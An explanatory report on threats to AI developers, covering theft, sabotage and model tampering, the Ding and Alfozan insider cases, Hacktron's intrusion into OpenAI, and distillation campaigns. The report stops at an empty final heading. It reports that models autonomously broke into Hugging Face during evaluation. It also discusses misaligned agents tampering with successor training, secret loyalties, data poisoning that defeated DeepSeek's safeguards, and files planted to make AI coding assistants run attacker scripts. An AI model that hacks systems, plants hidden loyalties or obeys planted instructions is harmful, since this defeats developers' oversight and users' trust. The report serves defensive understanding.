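# Espionage, sabotage and subversion against AI development, and the case for early defence

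## What is an attack on AI development, and who would carry one out?

An attack on AI development is a deliberate attempt to steal, obstruct or secretly alter the work of building an AI model. The obvious targets are frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time, and the companies that make them. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Much of what that money buys is stored as computer files, which an intruder can copy or change without anything appearing to be missing.

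Attacks come in three kinds. *Espionage* means covertly taking secrets, such as the model itself, the code, the data or the research plans. *Sabotage* means slowing, degrading or destroying a project's work, equipment or sites. *Subversion* means secretly altering a model so that it serves the attacker's interests. A subverted model has to keep working well or its owner would stop using it, so it can be much harder to notice than a wrecked data centre.

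Information security has three older terms for what a defender protects: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and systems remain authentic and uncorrupted) and availability (systems run when people need them). Espionage breaches confidentiality, subversion breaches integrity, and sabotage usually breaches availability. The exception is sabotage of the model itself. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) uses "model sabotage" for an attack that makes a model less intelligent or less efficient, and classifies it as a breach of integrity because the attacker has changed the model without switching anything off.

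Banerjee and Aarne also think that defenders have spread their effort unevenly. Outages immediately cost a company revenue, so market incentives protect availability. Confidentiality is getting more attention. Companies also have reputational reasons to prevent tampering, but when the two researchers wrote, they found no framework that mapped the threats to integrity or set levels of protection against them.

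An attack on AI development targets a model or the project behind it. Misuse of a finished AI system is a different subject, because the model is the tool and the victim is somebody else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI this way in their cyber operations. The distinction is less clear inside AI companies, where the same access could allow an employee to do either. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) covers employees who might use an unreleased model for bioweapons work or large cyberattacks, which is misuse, as well as employees who might maliciously modify the model, which is subversion.

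### What an attacker could reach at each stage

Building a frontier model starts with hardware, since training takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers own and others rent. A thief at this stage might want chip designs or the chips themselves. In November 2026 the Indian news agency PTI relayed a report that China's Ministry of State Security had set up a working group under its chief, Chen Yixin, to help Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips and to collect intelligence on the semiconductor industry (Deccan Chronicle, *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority*, 2026). A saboteur would instead target the data centre's power, cooling and networks. Someone in the supply chain could also alter a component before it reaches the developer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for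 protecting AI labs against the most capable states, calls for physical inspection and tests for counterfeits for this reason.

Thiergart and colleagues list code and research findings as assets alongside the models themselves, because a rival who has the methods could build something comparable without access to the original model. Attackers could also sabotage code. Banerjee and Aarne don't analyse bugs planted in training software, but they call such attacks "quite plausible", especially in an intense arms race between the United States and China. A bug that only wastes computing time could look like an ordinary mistake.

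Training data are another target. Developers gather text, images and other material from across the internet, then clean and filter it. A thief could take the finished dataset or the filtering rules. The rules may be more useful to someone planning another attack, because an attacker who knows how the filters work can write material that passes them. Since training sets include public web pages, an outsider can also try to plant material in them without breaking in, a technique researchers call data poisoning. A May 2025 information sheet by American and allied security agencies, hosted by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), lists the data supply chain and poisoned data as two of its three main areas of risk.

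In pre-training, the first phase, the model works through billions or trillions of examples while the training software adjusts its *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in its network. The run lasts weeks or months, so a stoppage is expensive. Vandalising the weights directly is unlikely to work, because developers save copies throughout the run and log the model's error at each one, and random changes show up as a sudden jump in that error.

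Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge but limited ability to give users what they want. Developers then refine it in post-training, using selected examples and rewards for good answers. Post-training takes less computing power than pre-training but a great deal of human labour. Most of its data are private, so employees and contractors have a better opportunity to poison them than outsiders do. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably check these data less rigorously than web material, because companies expect poison to come from outside.

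Training produces a set of stored weights, and anyone who has them can run the model, so they are an obvious target for espionage. Deleting them achieves little if the developer keeps copies elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap, in which the attacker trains a tampered version separately and replaces the real one with it. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, would reveal the swap, but only if someone compares it with a trusted record.

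Finally, the developer builds the model into a product and opens it to customers through a website or programming interface. An attacker with only a customer account can collect the model's answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. Attackers can also knock the service offline by flooding it with junk traffic. Some developers train on users' ratings, so a group of accounts could try to shift a model's behaviour by approving bad answers.

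At a lab close to automating AI research entirely, the main target could be a model that no outsider has ever used, rather than the public service. Thiergart and colleagues argue that at that point a model's value comes increasingly from the research it speeds up inside the company and less from sales to customers.

### Who would attack, and what they want

States have the strongest motives and the best means. A government may want to acquire a model that can accelerate research, which calls for espionage, or to stop a rival from having one, which calls for sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues take both incentives to be strong. Subversion can also give a government covert influence over systems on which the other side relies. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of an autonomous drone that passes every test and then fails to engage any target with a particular marking.

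Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the most likely to tamper with models because states have large budgets, stocks of software flaws that nobody else knows about, and a record of operations against nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. But an attack on a foreign company damages diplomatic relations and may bring retaliation if the victim traces it. A secret software flaw may also lose its value once a defender has seen it exploited, so a state will not use one on a minor target. The ranking is relative, and Banerjee and Aarne concede that a state is unlikely to invest heavily in degrading a rival's models at current capability levels, when there is no urgent race to human-level AI and weapons development does not yet depend on AI. They do find it plausible that AI will soon become central to weapons and their development, and would then expect states to attempt such sabotage.

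Rival companies want to catch up cheaply. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. The accusation comes from one government, and no court has ruled on it. Companies can also be hard to separate from the state. If the report about the chip-buying group is right, an intelligence service was buying chips for private firms.

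Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off their list of likely tamperers because criminals want money. A criminal can sell a stolen model or hold a locked computer system to ransom, but secretly altering a model earns nothing by itself and takes more skill than ordinary cybercrime. Banerjee and Aarne do consider one scheme that might pay. If investment funds rely on language models for analysis, a criminal could bias a model in favour of certain shares and buy them first. But the criminal could not predict how far the model would sway actual trades, would have to time the purchases to match, and would risk drawing the attention of market regulators. The argument is convincing for criminals who work for themselves but weaker for those paid by a state, and it does not apply to theft or extortion, which are clearly profitable.

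An insider is someone who misuses legitimate access. Insiders may act on their own, out of conviction or a grudge, or a foreign service may recruit or coerce them, so they are a means of attack as well as a type of attacker. Banerjee and Aarne call insider tampering moderately likely because, although the threat of prison deters people, an employee who decides to act already knows the systems and the gaps in the monitoring. The legal deterrent also has a gap. The US Economic Espionage Act covers work for a foreign government, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers an employee who subverts a model through access that the company gave them.

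Executives are a particular concern because a chief executive can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. A chief executive might also be tempted to give a very powerful model a *secret loyalty*, a lasting disposition to advance a hidden party's interests. Junior researchers lack that authority, but they handle the training data and weights every day and attract less notice.

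Terrorist groups might want to bias a widely used model towards their cause, or to disable military systems that depend on AI. Banerjee and Aarne think such groups are moderately likely to attempt an attack but less likely than a state to succeed, because small budgets and limited skills make them more likely to resort to crude poisoning of public data, which defenders can catch more easily. They add that AI hacking tools could narrow the skill gap. Their ranking does not list people who oppose AI itself as a separate group. Most of that opposition is lawful campaigning. Anyone who went further would presumably want to stop the work, so sabotage would be more useful to them than theft or subtly altering a model.

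Banerjee and Aarne also list misaligned AI agents, whose goals differ from those their developers intended, as possible attackers. Such an agent might tamper with the training of its successor, though Banerjee and Aarne doubted that the models of the time were capable of it. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a distinct form of insider. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had autonomously broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*).

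### Chinese developers as targets

Banerjee and Aarne treat American companies as the victims, yet their main real-world case of tampering concerns a Chinese model. In 2025 a security researcher who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. The company's R1 model learned from it, and users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. He acted alone, without inside access or government backing, so the case shows that this kind of tampering is possible but is little evidence of what states have tried.

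DeepSeek had already suffered an attack on its service. On 27 January 2025, as its new assistant topped Apple's download chart, the company reported "large-scale malicious attacks" and limited new registrations. The security firm NSFocus recorded three waves of junk traffic between 25 and 27 January (TechTarget, *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks*). A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster dated the start to 3 January and traced a later password-guessing attack to American internet addresses (The Star, *Cyberattack on DeepSeek, including brute-force assault, started in US*, 2025). The BBC could not verify the American origin (Saudi Gazette, *China's DeepSeek AI under 'large-scale malicious attacks'*, 2025). The disruption is well documented, but the attackers are unknown. Even a confirmed address would not identify them, because attackers routinely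 work through other people's machines.

The Chinese government acts as if it has secrets to protect. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the state security minister, named espionage and data leaks among the dangers that AI poses to China. That same month, China introduced exit bans for citizens it considers a danger to its industrial or technological security. By then, China and the United States had been accusing each other of stealing AI capabilities for months, according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

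Some leading AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had needed official approval to travel abroad since earlier in the year. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), published by the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, relayed a Bloomberg report whose unnamed sources said the rule now extended to some spouses and children and was meant to keep technology and expertise from reaching the United States. The restrictions are evidence of what the Chinese government fears, but they don't show that any theft has happened. They apply to people because a researcher can take a training method abroad without copying any files.

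## How do insiders and recruited contacts take AI secrets?

The best-documented theft from a leading AI developer was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Over about a year, he copied more than a thousand confidential documents to a personal account while seeking employers and investors in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August and sentenced him in September to slightly less than a year in prison. Both sides are appealing.

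### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, and the job gave him access to confidential documents about them. The secrets in the case were about the hardware and software used to train and run models, not model weights. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, they covered Google's custom AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a network card that moves data quickly between machines. Someone with these documents would still need chips, data and researchers. But prosecutors argued that the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process", according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

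The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* summarises the original indictment of March 2024. Prosecutors alleged that Ding copied text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own cloud account. In that form the material got past the software Google uses to catch confidential data leaving its network. The uploads ran from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

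Published figures for how much the ex-Google engineer took differ because they count different things. The first indictment referred to more than 500 files. By the post-trial hearings, the government counted 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors claimed only 105 of the documents as trade secrets. The Justice Department's figure of "more than two thousand pages" probably refers to those 105 documents.

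In June 2022, within weeks of Ding's first upload, the head of a young Chinese technology company offered him the post of chief technology officer. From late October he spent five months in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for the company. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build computing platforms for training large models. He pitched it to investors in Beijing that November while still working for Google. According to The Wire China, he claimed on a slide that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing platforms on that scale. He also applied to a Shanghai "talent plan", a government programme that rewards people with foreign expertise for bringing it to China.

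Google did not know about any of this. According to the indictment, Ding had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building in December 2023 so that he would seem to be at work in the United States. Bloomberg Government reports that the scheme failed because Google learned of his public pitch in Beijing and locked him out of its network. That was at least eighteen months after the first upload and about half a year after the last. Google's network monitoring had missed the copying.

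At trial, Ding's lawyers used Google's loose controls as a defence. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The lawyers argued that Google had not, because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents and Google labelled its confidential material incoherently. The jury convicted him on every count after three hours, and Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June 2026, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reported. The argument failed in court, but the access it described is still worrying, because it would have given a foreign recruiter more than 160,000 people to approach for those documents.

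### Why the espionage convictions fell

The Economic Espionage Act contains two crimes, and prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of each, one for each of seven categories of secret. To prove *theft of trade secrets* (section 1832 of the federal criminal code), they had to show that he meant the secrets to economically benefit someone other than Google, who could be Ding himself. To prove *economic espionage* (section 1831), they had to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Each theft count carries up to 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine, and each espionage count up to 15 years and $5 million, according to Reuters.

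In 2025 Ding asked Judge Chhabria to dismiss the economic espionage counts, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft and that he had not disclosed the secrets to anyone. Chhabria refused. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reported his reasoning that the law requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, and that the benefit to the government can be reputational, strategic or tactical. But Chhabria also called it "dubious" that Ding had wanted to help the Chinese state and not just himself.

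Prosecutors went to trial with Ding's talent-plan application, in which he promised to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international standards. They also had evidence that he meant to help two state-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and custom chips. The timing was a problem for prosecutors because the evidence of his interest in working with state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards, months after he had finished uploading the files.

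At a hearing in June 2026, Judge Chhabria said it was "very hard" to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors argued that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies from as early as May 2022, and that he was continuing the same crime when he downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023. The December download would have solved the timing problem, because Ding's interest in state partners was documented by then, but Chhabria said prosecutors had never presented it to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer told Chhabria that prosecutors could have fixed the gap at trial "with a few sentences".

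On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give it secrets. He said that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

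The ruling also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, conclude that even a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent, which makes sense because a thief without a clear plan leaves a jury little evidence of whom the theft was meant to benefit.

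Prosecutors can win such cases. In August 2024 a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit (2024), upheld the conviction of Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at the turbine maker GE Power, for conspiring to commit economic espionage. According to Midpage's *United States v. Zheng* (2024), Zheng sent hidden files to a co-conspirator in China and sought funding and partnerships from Chinese government bodies for businesses built on similar technology. Even with this evidence of a partner and links to the state, the jury did not convict him on several of the other charges.

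On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding for the seven thefts to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports disagree on the fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, put it at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) put it at $25,000.

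The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up incubator that had given it seed money in exchange for a stake, and on three entities linked to the incubator. The department accuses Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in or benefiting from significant theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and denied that the country's AI achievements had anything to do with stolen secrets.

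Many accounts of the case are now wrong or were always imprecise. FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), a think-tank brief published days after the verdict, reported the espionage convictions correctly but also described Ding as stealing "on behalf of the Chinese government", which prosecutors never had to prove. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* made a similar mistake in August by attributing the acquittal to a failure to prove that he was working for China. As of December 2026, the courts have upheld the theft convictions of Ding, who had commercial ties to China, but have found no adequate proof that he meant the theft to benefit the Chinese state.

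### The recording device at OpenAI

An insider can also eavesdrop on conversations. On 9 October 2026 federal authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. They charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications, an offence that carries up to five years in prison. He is presumed innocent and has not yet been tried.

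Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint. OpenAI staff found the recorder on about 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, and the company concluded that it had been there for about two days. Prosecutors allege that cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it, and that on 5 October he went in and appeared to look behind the television. They allege that security staff opened a bag he had left in another room that same day and found his wallet, identity card and a similar device. Prosecutors also cite his searches for information on OpenAI's meeting rooms and calendars, and his questions to a chatbot about building a recorder.

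Executives used the room for confidential technical, commercial and strategic discussions, according to *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026). A recording of such a meeting could reveal research plans without any file leaving the network. OpenAI says no weights, source code or customer data were taken, but that statement doesn't cover what people said aloud. The recorder's contents were encrypted, and by mid-October the authorities had released nothing that showed what it had captured.

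No foreign government is alleged to have directed Alfozan. Most of the claims about Saudi Arabia come from arguments over bail. On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered him held until trial. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) reported prosecutors' allegations that a member of the Saudi royal family was recruiting him for a job on a planned AI initiative, and that the Saudi consulate had offered to help fund his release. Prosecutors also alleged that a Saudi military official bought tickets home for Alfozan's wife and infant son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). If true, these allegations would mean he had a place to flee to and people to help him get there, but they don't show that anyone asked him to record a meeting.

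Prosecutors have since also accused him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential files, according to a 24 November report, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). The Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026) reported that he allegedly recorded dozens of meetings. If so, the recording probably went on for longer than the two days the device spent behind the television.

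On the same day, Tse changed course and allowed Alfozan to leave jail on a $1 million bond, over the prosecutors' objections. His lawyer wrote in the motion for release that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was assuming, without support, that their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The bail ruling doesn't decide whether he is guilty. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

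The charge is modest for a case that the US attorney has called a matter of national security. It concerns the act of listening, so prosecutors won't have to prove whom the accused meant to benefit, the problem that undid the espionage case against Ding. They do allege state direction when they believe they can prove it. The Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged* describes an earlier case in which the same office accused three men of acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia by passing on information about Twitter users. The office has not brought that charge against Alfozan.

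### Nvidia, Megaspeed and other outside contacts

A foreign intelligence service with no employee inside a company can still get close to someone with influence there. In November 2026, news reports said that the then chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, who has since left the post, had been in a relationship with a woman suspected of spying for China. *Nvidia Scandal Raises New Concerns About Scale of Chinese Spying* (Martin and Heijmans, 2026) and AFP's *AI and spies* (2026) both describe her as suspected. Even if she did work for Chinese intelligence, that would not by itself show that she obtained a secret or influenced a decision.

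That autumn's allegations also involved Megaspeed, a company that buys Nvidia's chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so a friendly buyer elsewhere could be as useful to a Chinese developer as a stolen design. No one has proved that Megaspeed acted for Chinese intelligence, or that anyone used the relationship with the chief executive to get chips. The Indian news agency's report of a Chinese intelligence group for acquiring chips would, if accurate, supply a motive, but it would not show that this company or this woman was involved.

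A German case shows more clearly how recruiters might cultivate outside experts, though it too rests on allegations. Martin and Heijmans report that German prosecutors accuse a married couple of posing as interpreters and car-industry employees to befriend professors of AI, computer science and aerospace. The couple allegedly drew some of them to China to give paid lectures, which were supposedly for civilian purposes but were delivered to audiences from state arms companies. A professor in that position might never realise who the client was, and would have no reason to hide the trip.

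Outsiders can also seek access by applying for jobs. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing before its November 2026 stock-market listing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes the passage and reports that Anthropic also warned in the filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join.

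Companies about to sell shares have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, so the warning about pressure on staff is weak evidence that it has happened. The statement about applicants is stronger evidence because it describes something Anthropic says has already happened. But Anthropic doesn't say in the quoted passage who sent the applicants, or whether anyone did. An applicant using a false identity may want a salary rather than secrets. AI companies have responded by vetting people more closely and hiring from intelligence agencies.

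### Why known cases are a poor guide to the rest

These cases depended mostly on ordinary access. Ding could open the documents because his job required them. If the allegations are true, Alfozan wasn't allowed into one room but could walk around the building that contained it. A false applicant is trying to get the same freedom. Access controls can limit what each person can reach, but a company can't develop a model without letting somebody read the research and handle the code.

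Discovery tends to come late and may depend on luck. OpenAI found the device behind its television quickly, but that is little evidence of whether earlier recordings were made. Identifying whom an insider works for is even harder. After more than two years of investigation and litigation, prosecutors had Ding's files, emails and business plans but still could not satisfy the judge about whom he had meant to benefit at the time of the theft.

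The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. Ding gave himself away because he wanted investors and had to tell them about his experience at Google. Someone who copied the same documents for an intelligence service would have had no reason to do so. Court records therefore probably overrepresent insiders who make mistakes, and may also overrepresent people who steal for their own profit, while disciplined state agents are the most likely to be missing.

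Further selection after a theft is discovered affects which cases become public. A company may quietly dismiss someone rather than tell customers and investors that it lost its secrets. Prosecutors then choose cases they can prove in open court, ideally without revealing more of the stolen material or how investigators learned of the theft. If they investigate mainly people with ties to China, most of the people they catch will have such ties, which is one of the dangers of ethnic profiling. Other thefts do reach the courts. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* describes a man working in Arizona who admitted to a conspiracy to steal semiconductor design data and was sentenced to time served.

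Press coverage has the opposite effect, because people count suspicions and charges as established spying. A tally of 2026 headlines could easily include Ding as a Chinese agent, Alfozan as a Saudi agent and Nvidia as a company that China had infiltrated, though no court has found any of these claims to be true. The public record therefore probably undercounts careful thieves and overcounts spies, so the number of known cases can't be scaled up to estimate how much has been stolen. Ding's case does give some idea of how long copying can go unnoticed, since he had eighteen months even though the judge described him as disorganised.

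## How are models stolen or copied from outside a company?

An outsider can break into a developer's network, steal from one of its suppliers, or buy access to its model and train another model on the answers. An intruder could take the code or the weights, which encode a model's core capabilities, according to the American think tank RAND. A supplier has only what the developer has shared with it, such as training data or passwords, although a stolen password may give the thief access to much more. Training on the answers produces a new model with some of the original's abilities.

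Stolen weights are the most valuable of these because they are the model itself. A thief with enough chips can run it at full strength and without most of its maker's safeguards. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic screen requests, look for abuse and close accounts on their own servers, which a thief doesn't use. They also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can undo this with some further training.

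As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights from a leading developer. The closest cases involve smaller targets. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two that Google reported. In one, attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to release them unless it paid. In the other, they took source code, prompts and model scripts from an AI media generation company, also for extortion. Extortionists have to tell their victims about the theft, but a government that wanted to use stolen weights would keep quiet, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened.

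### How Hacktron reached OpenAI's code

In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron got from OpenAI's public help forum to its private code in less than 72 hours. They published their account, *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), in September. They chose the forum because people could sign in to it with their OpenAI accounts, so control of the forum might lead to control of the accounts.

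The forum runs on software from another company, Discourse, and that software used an open-source library to process some uploaded images. On 23 July the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, a copy of the forum software and asked it to look for security problems in the library. Claude found that the installed version lacked some security fixes. By 25 July the researchers had used the resulting flaw to take control of the forum. A separate mistake in OpenAI's sign-in system then let them take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts, which were linked to OpenAI's code through its coding agent, Codex.

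To prove they had access without reading anything sensitive, they used an employee's Codex to propose a harmless change in OpenAI's main internal code repository, then stopped. OpenAI fixed the flaw on its side about 14 hours after their first report and later paid them $6,500. It also revoked the affected login sessions, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI noted that its bounty rules excluded attacks on the forum, so the payment was only for the flaw in its own systems.

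Hacktron sells security services and benefits from a dramatic story, but OpenAI confirmed the central finding by paying for it and fixing the flaw. The researchers did not show that they could reach any weights. Code is still valuable to a rival because it can reveal how a company trains its models. A limit on outgoing data could slow the theft of weights but would do little to protect code, because code files are small. A real intruder could also have kept reading, and rootxharsh and colleagues think the accounts could have given them access to employees' email and Slack messages too.

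Claude's contribution was important but narrow, because experienced researchers had already picked the forum, worked out why it mattered and narrowed the search to one library. The test is good evidence that a small team with a commercial model can get surprisingly far into a leading developer, but it doesn't show that the model could have done so alone.

### Theft through suppliers

The image library in the Hacktron test shows how a developer can inherit weaknesses from software it didn't write. The researchers later traced the same library to Slack, Meta and GitHub Enterprise. An attacker who tampers with popular software can therefore reach many companies at once, without choosing targets in advance.

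Google attributes a series of such attacks to a group called TeamPCP. According to Mitchell, the group took over developers' accounts and spread malicious versions of software packages through PyPI, npm and Docker Hub, three widely used public collections. The packages helped it steal login credentials and access private data that it could sell or use for extortion. The group also planted files meant to make AI coding assistants run its scripts, and added text to its malware to confuse AI security scanners.

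Mitchell does not name a frontier developer among TeamPCP's victims. But AI companies use the same public collections, and a stolen credential could let an intruder skip most of the work that Hacktron had to do. Attackers could also target data vendors. A rival who obtained a set of expert-written post-training examples would learn what a developer is trying to teach its next model, even if the thief never entered the developer's own network. Attackers could also use a supplier to plant poisoned software or data, but that would be sabotage or subversion rather than theft.

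Criminals also steal access to finished models. Google found that the average black-market price of logins for Gemini, Claude and some AI coding tools more than doubled in 2026. Some buyers presumably just want cheap access. Others can use the accounts to hide who is collecting a model's answers.

### How distillation works

Distillation is an ordinary technique that AI companies use on their own models, usually to make a smaller and cheaper version of a large one. It becomes contentious when a company distills another company's model at scale, against the owner's terms.

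Copying a model starts with prompts. A company that wants a better coding model might write tens of thousands of programming tasks, or have software write them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a typical prompt, with instructions for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. An honest customer could send the same request, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations.

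Next, the copier collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. A worked solution to a maths problem teaches the copy a method for solving the next one, which it would learn little about from the final answer alone. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

The copier then filters bad examples out of the collection, because the copy would learn from them too. It can test code by running it and check maths against known solutions. For essays or advice, it might use another model to grade the answers.

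Finally, the copier trains its own model on what remains. Models handle text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For a prompt x and a collected answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the training software adjusts the copy's weights to reduce

−Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the copy gives to each correct next token. The sum gets smaller as the copy becomes more likely to produce the collected answer. At no point does the copier need the original's weights.

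Answers are also useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade work against a set of criteria, so Claude in effect supplied the scores. This goes beyond imitation because the model being trained can discover good answers that Claude never wrote.

Distillation usually produces a partial copy. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that distillers could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models but could sell similar models for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported his claim that the copies "appear to match" American models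 at a fraction of the cost. Both claims can be true if a copy does well on the tasks its makers chose and falls short on others.

Anthropic also argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because someone copying a model's coding ability has no need to collect its refusals to help with bioweapons. But copiers can add their own restrictions. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to write politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid censored topics.

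### What the AI companies reported

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all disclosed distillation campaigns in February 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers. Lawfare noted that Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini. By September, Google was reporting that some campaigns against its models involved more than 100 million prompts.

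Anthropic published the most detail. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of them to the Chinese company MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Some of the request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

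This is fairly good evidence of who was collecting answers, although Anthropic has not published the underlying logs. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them advanced chips. Anthropic argues in the same post that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, which would mean that the chip restrictions work better than they seem to. The counts of exchanges cannot establish that, because they don't measure how much the companies' models improved.

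These attempts also come from outside China. Google attributed the attempts it blocked in 2025 to private companies and researchers around the world, not to state-backed hacking groups, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.

Anthropic expanded its accusations of distillation in September 2026, naming seven China-based labs. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), the alleged methods now included harvesting other people's exchanges with Claude.

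### The joint advisory of September 2026

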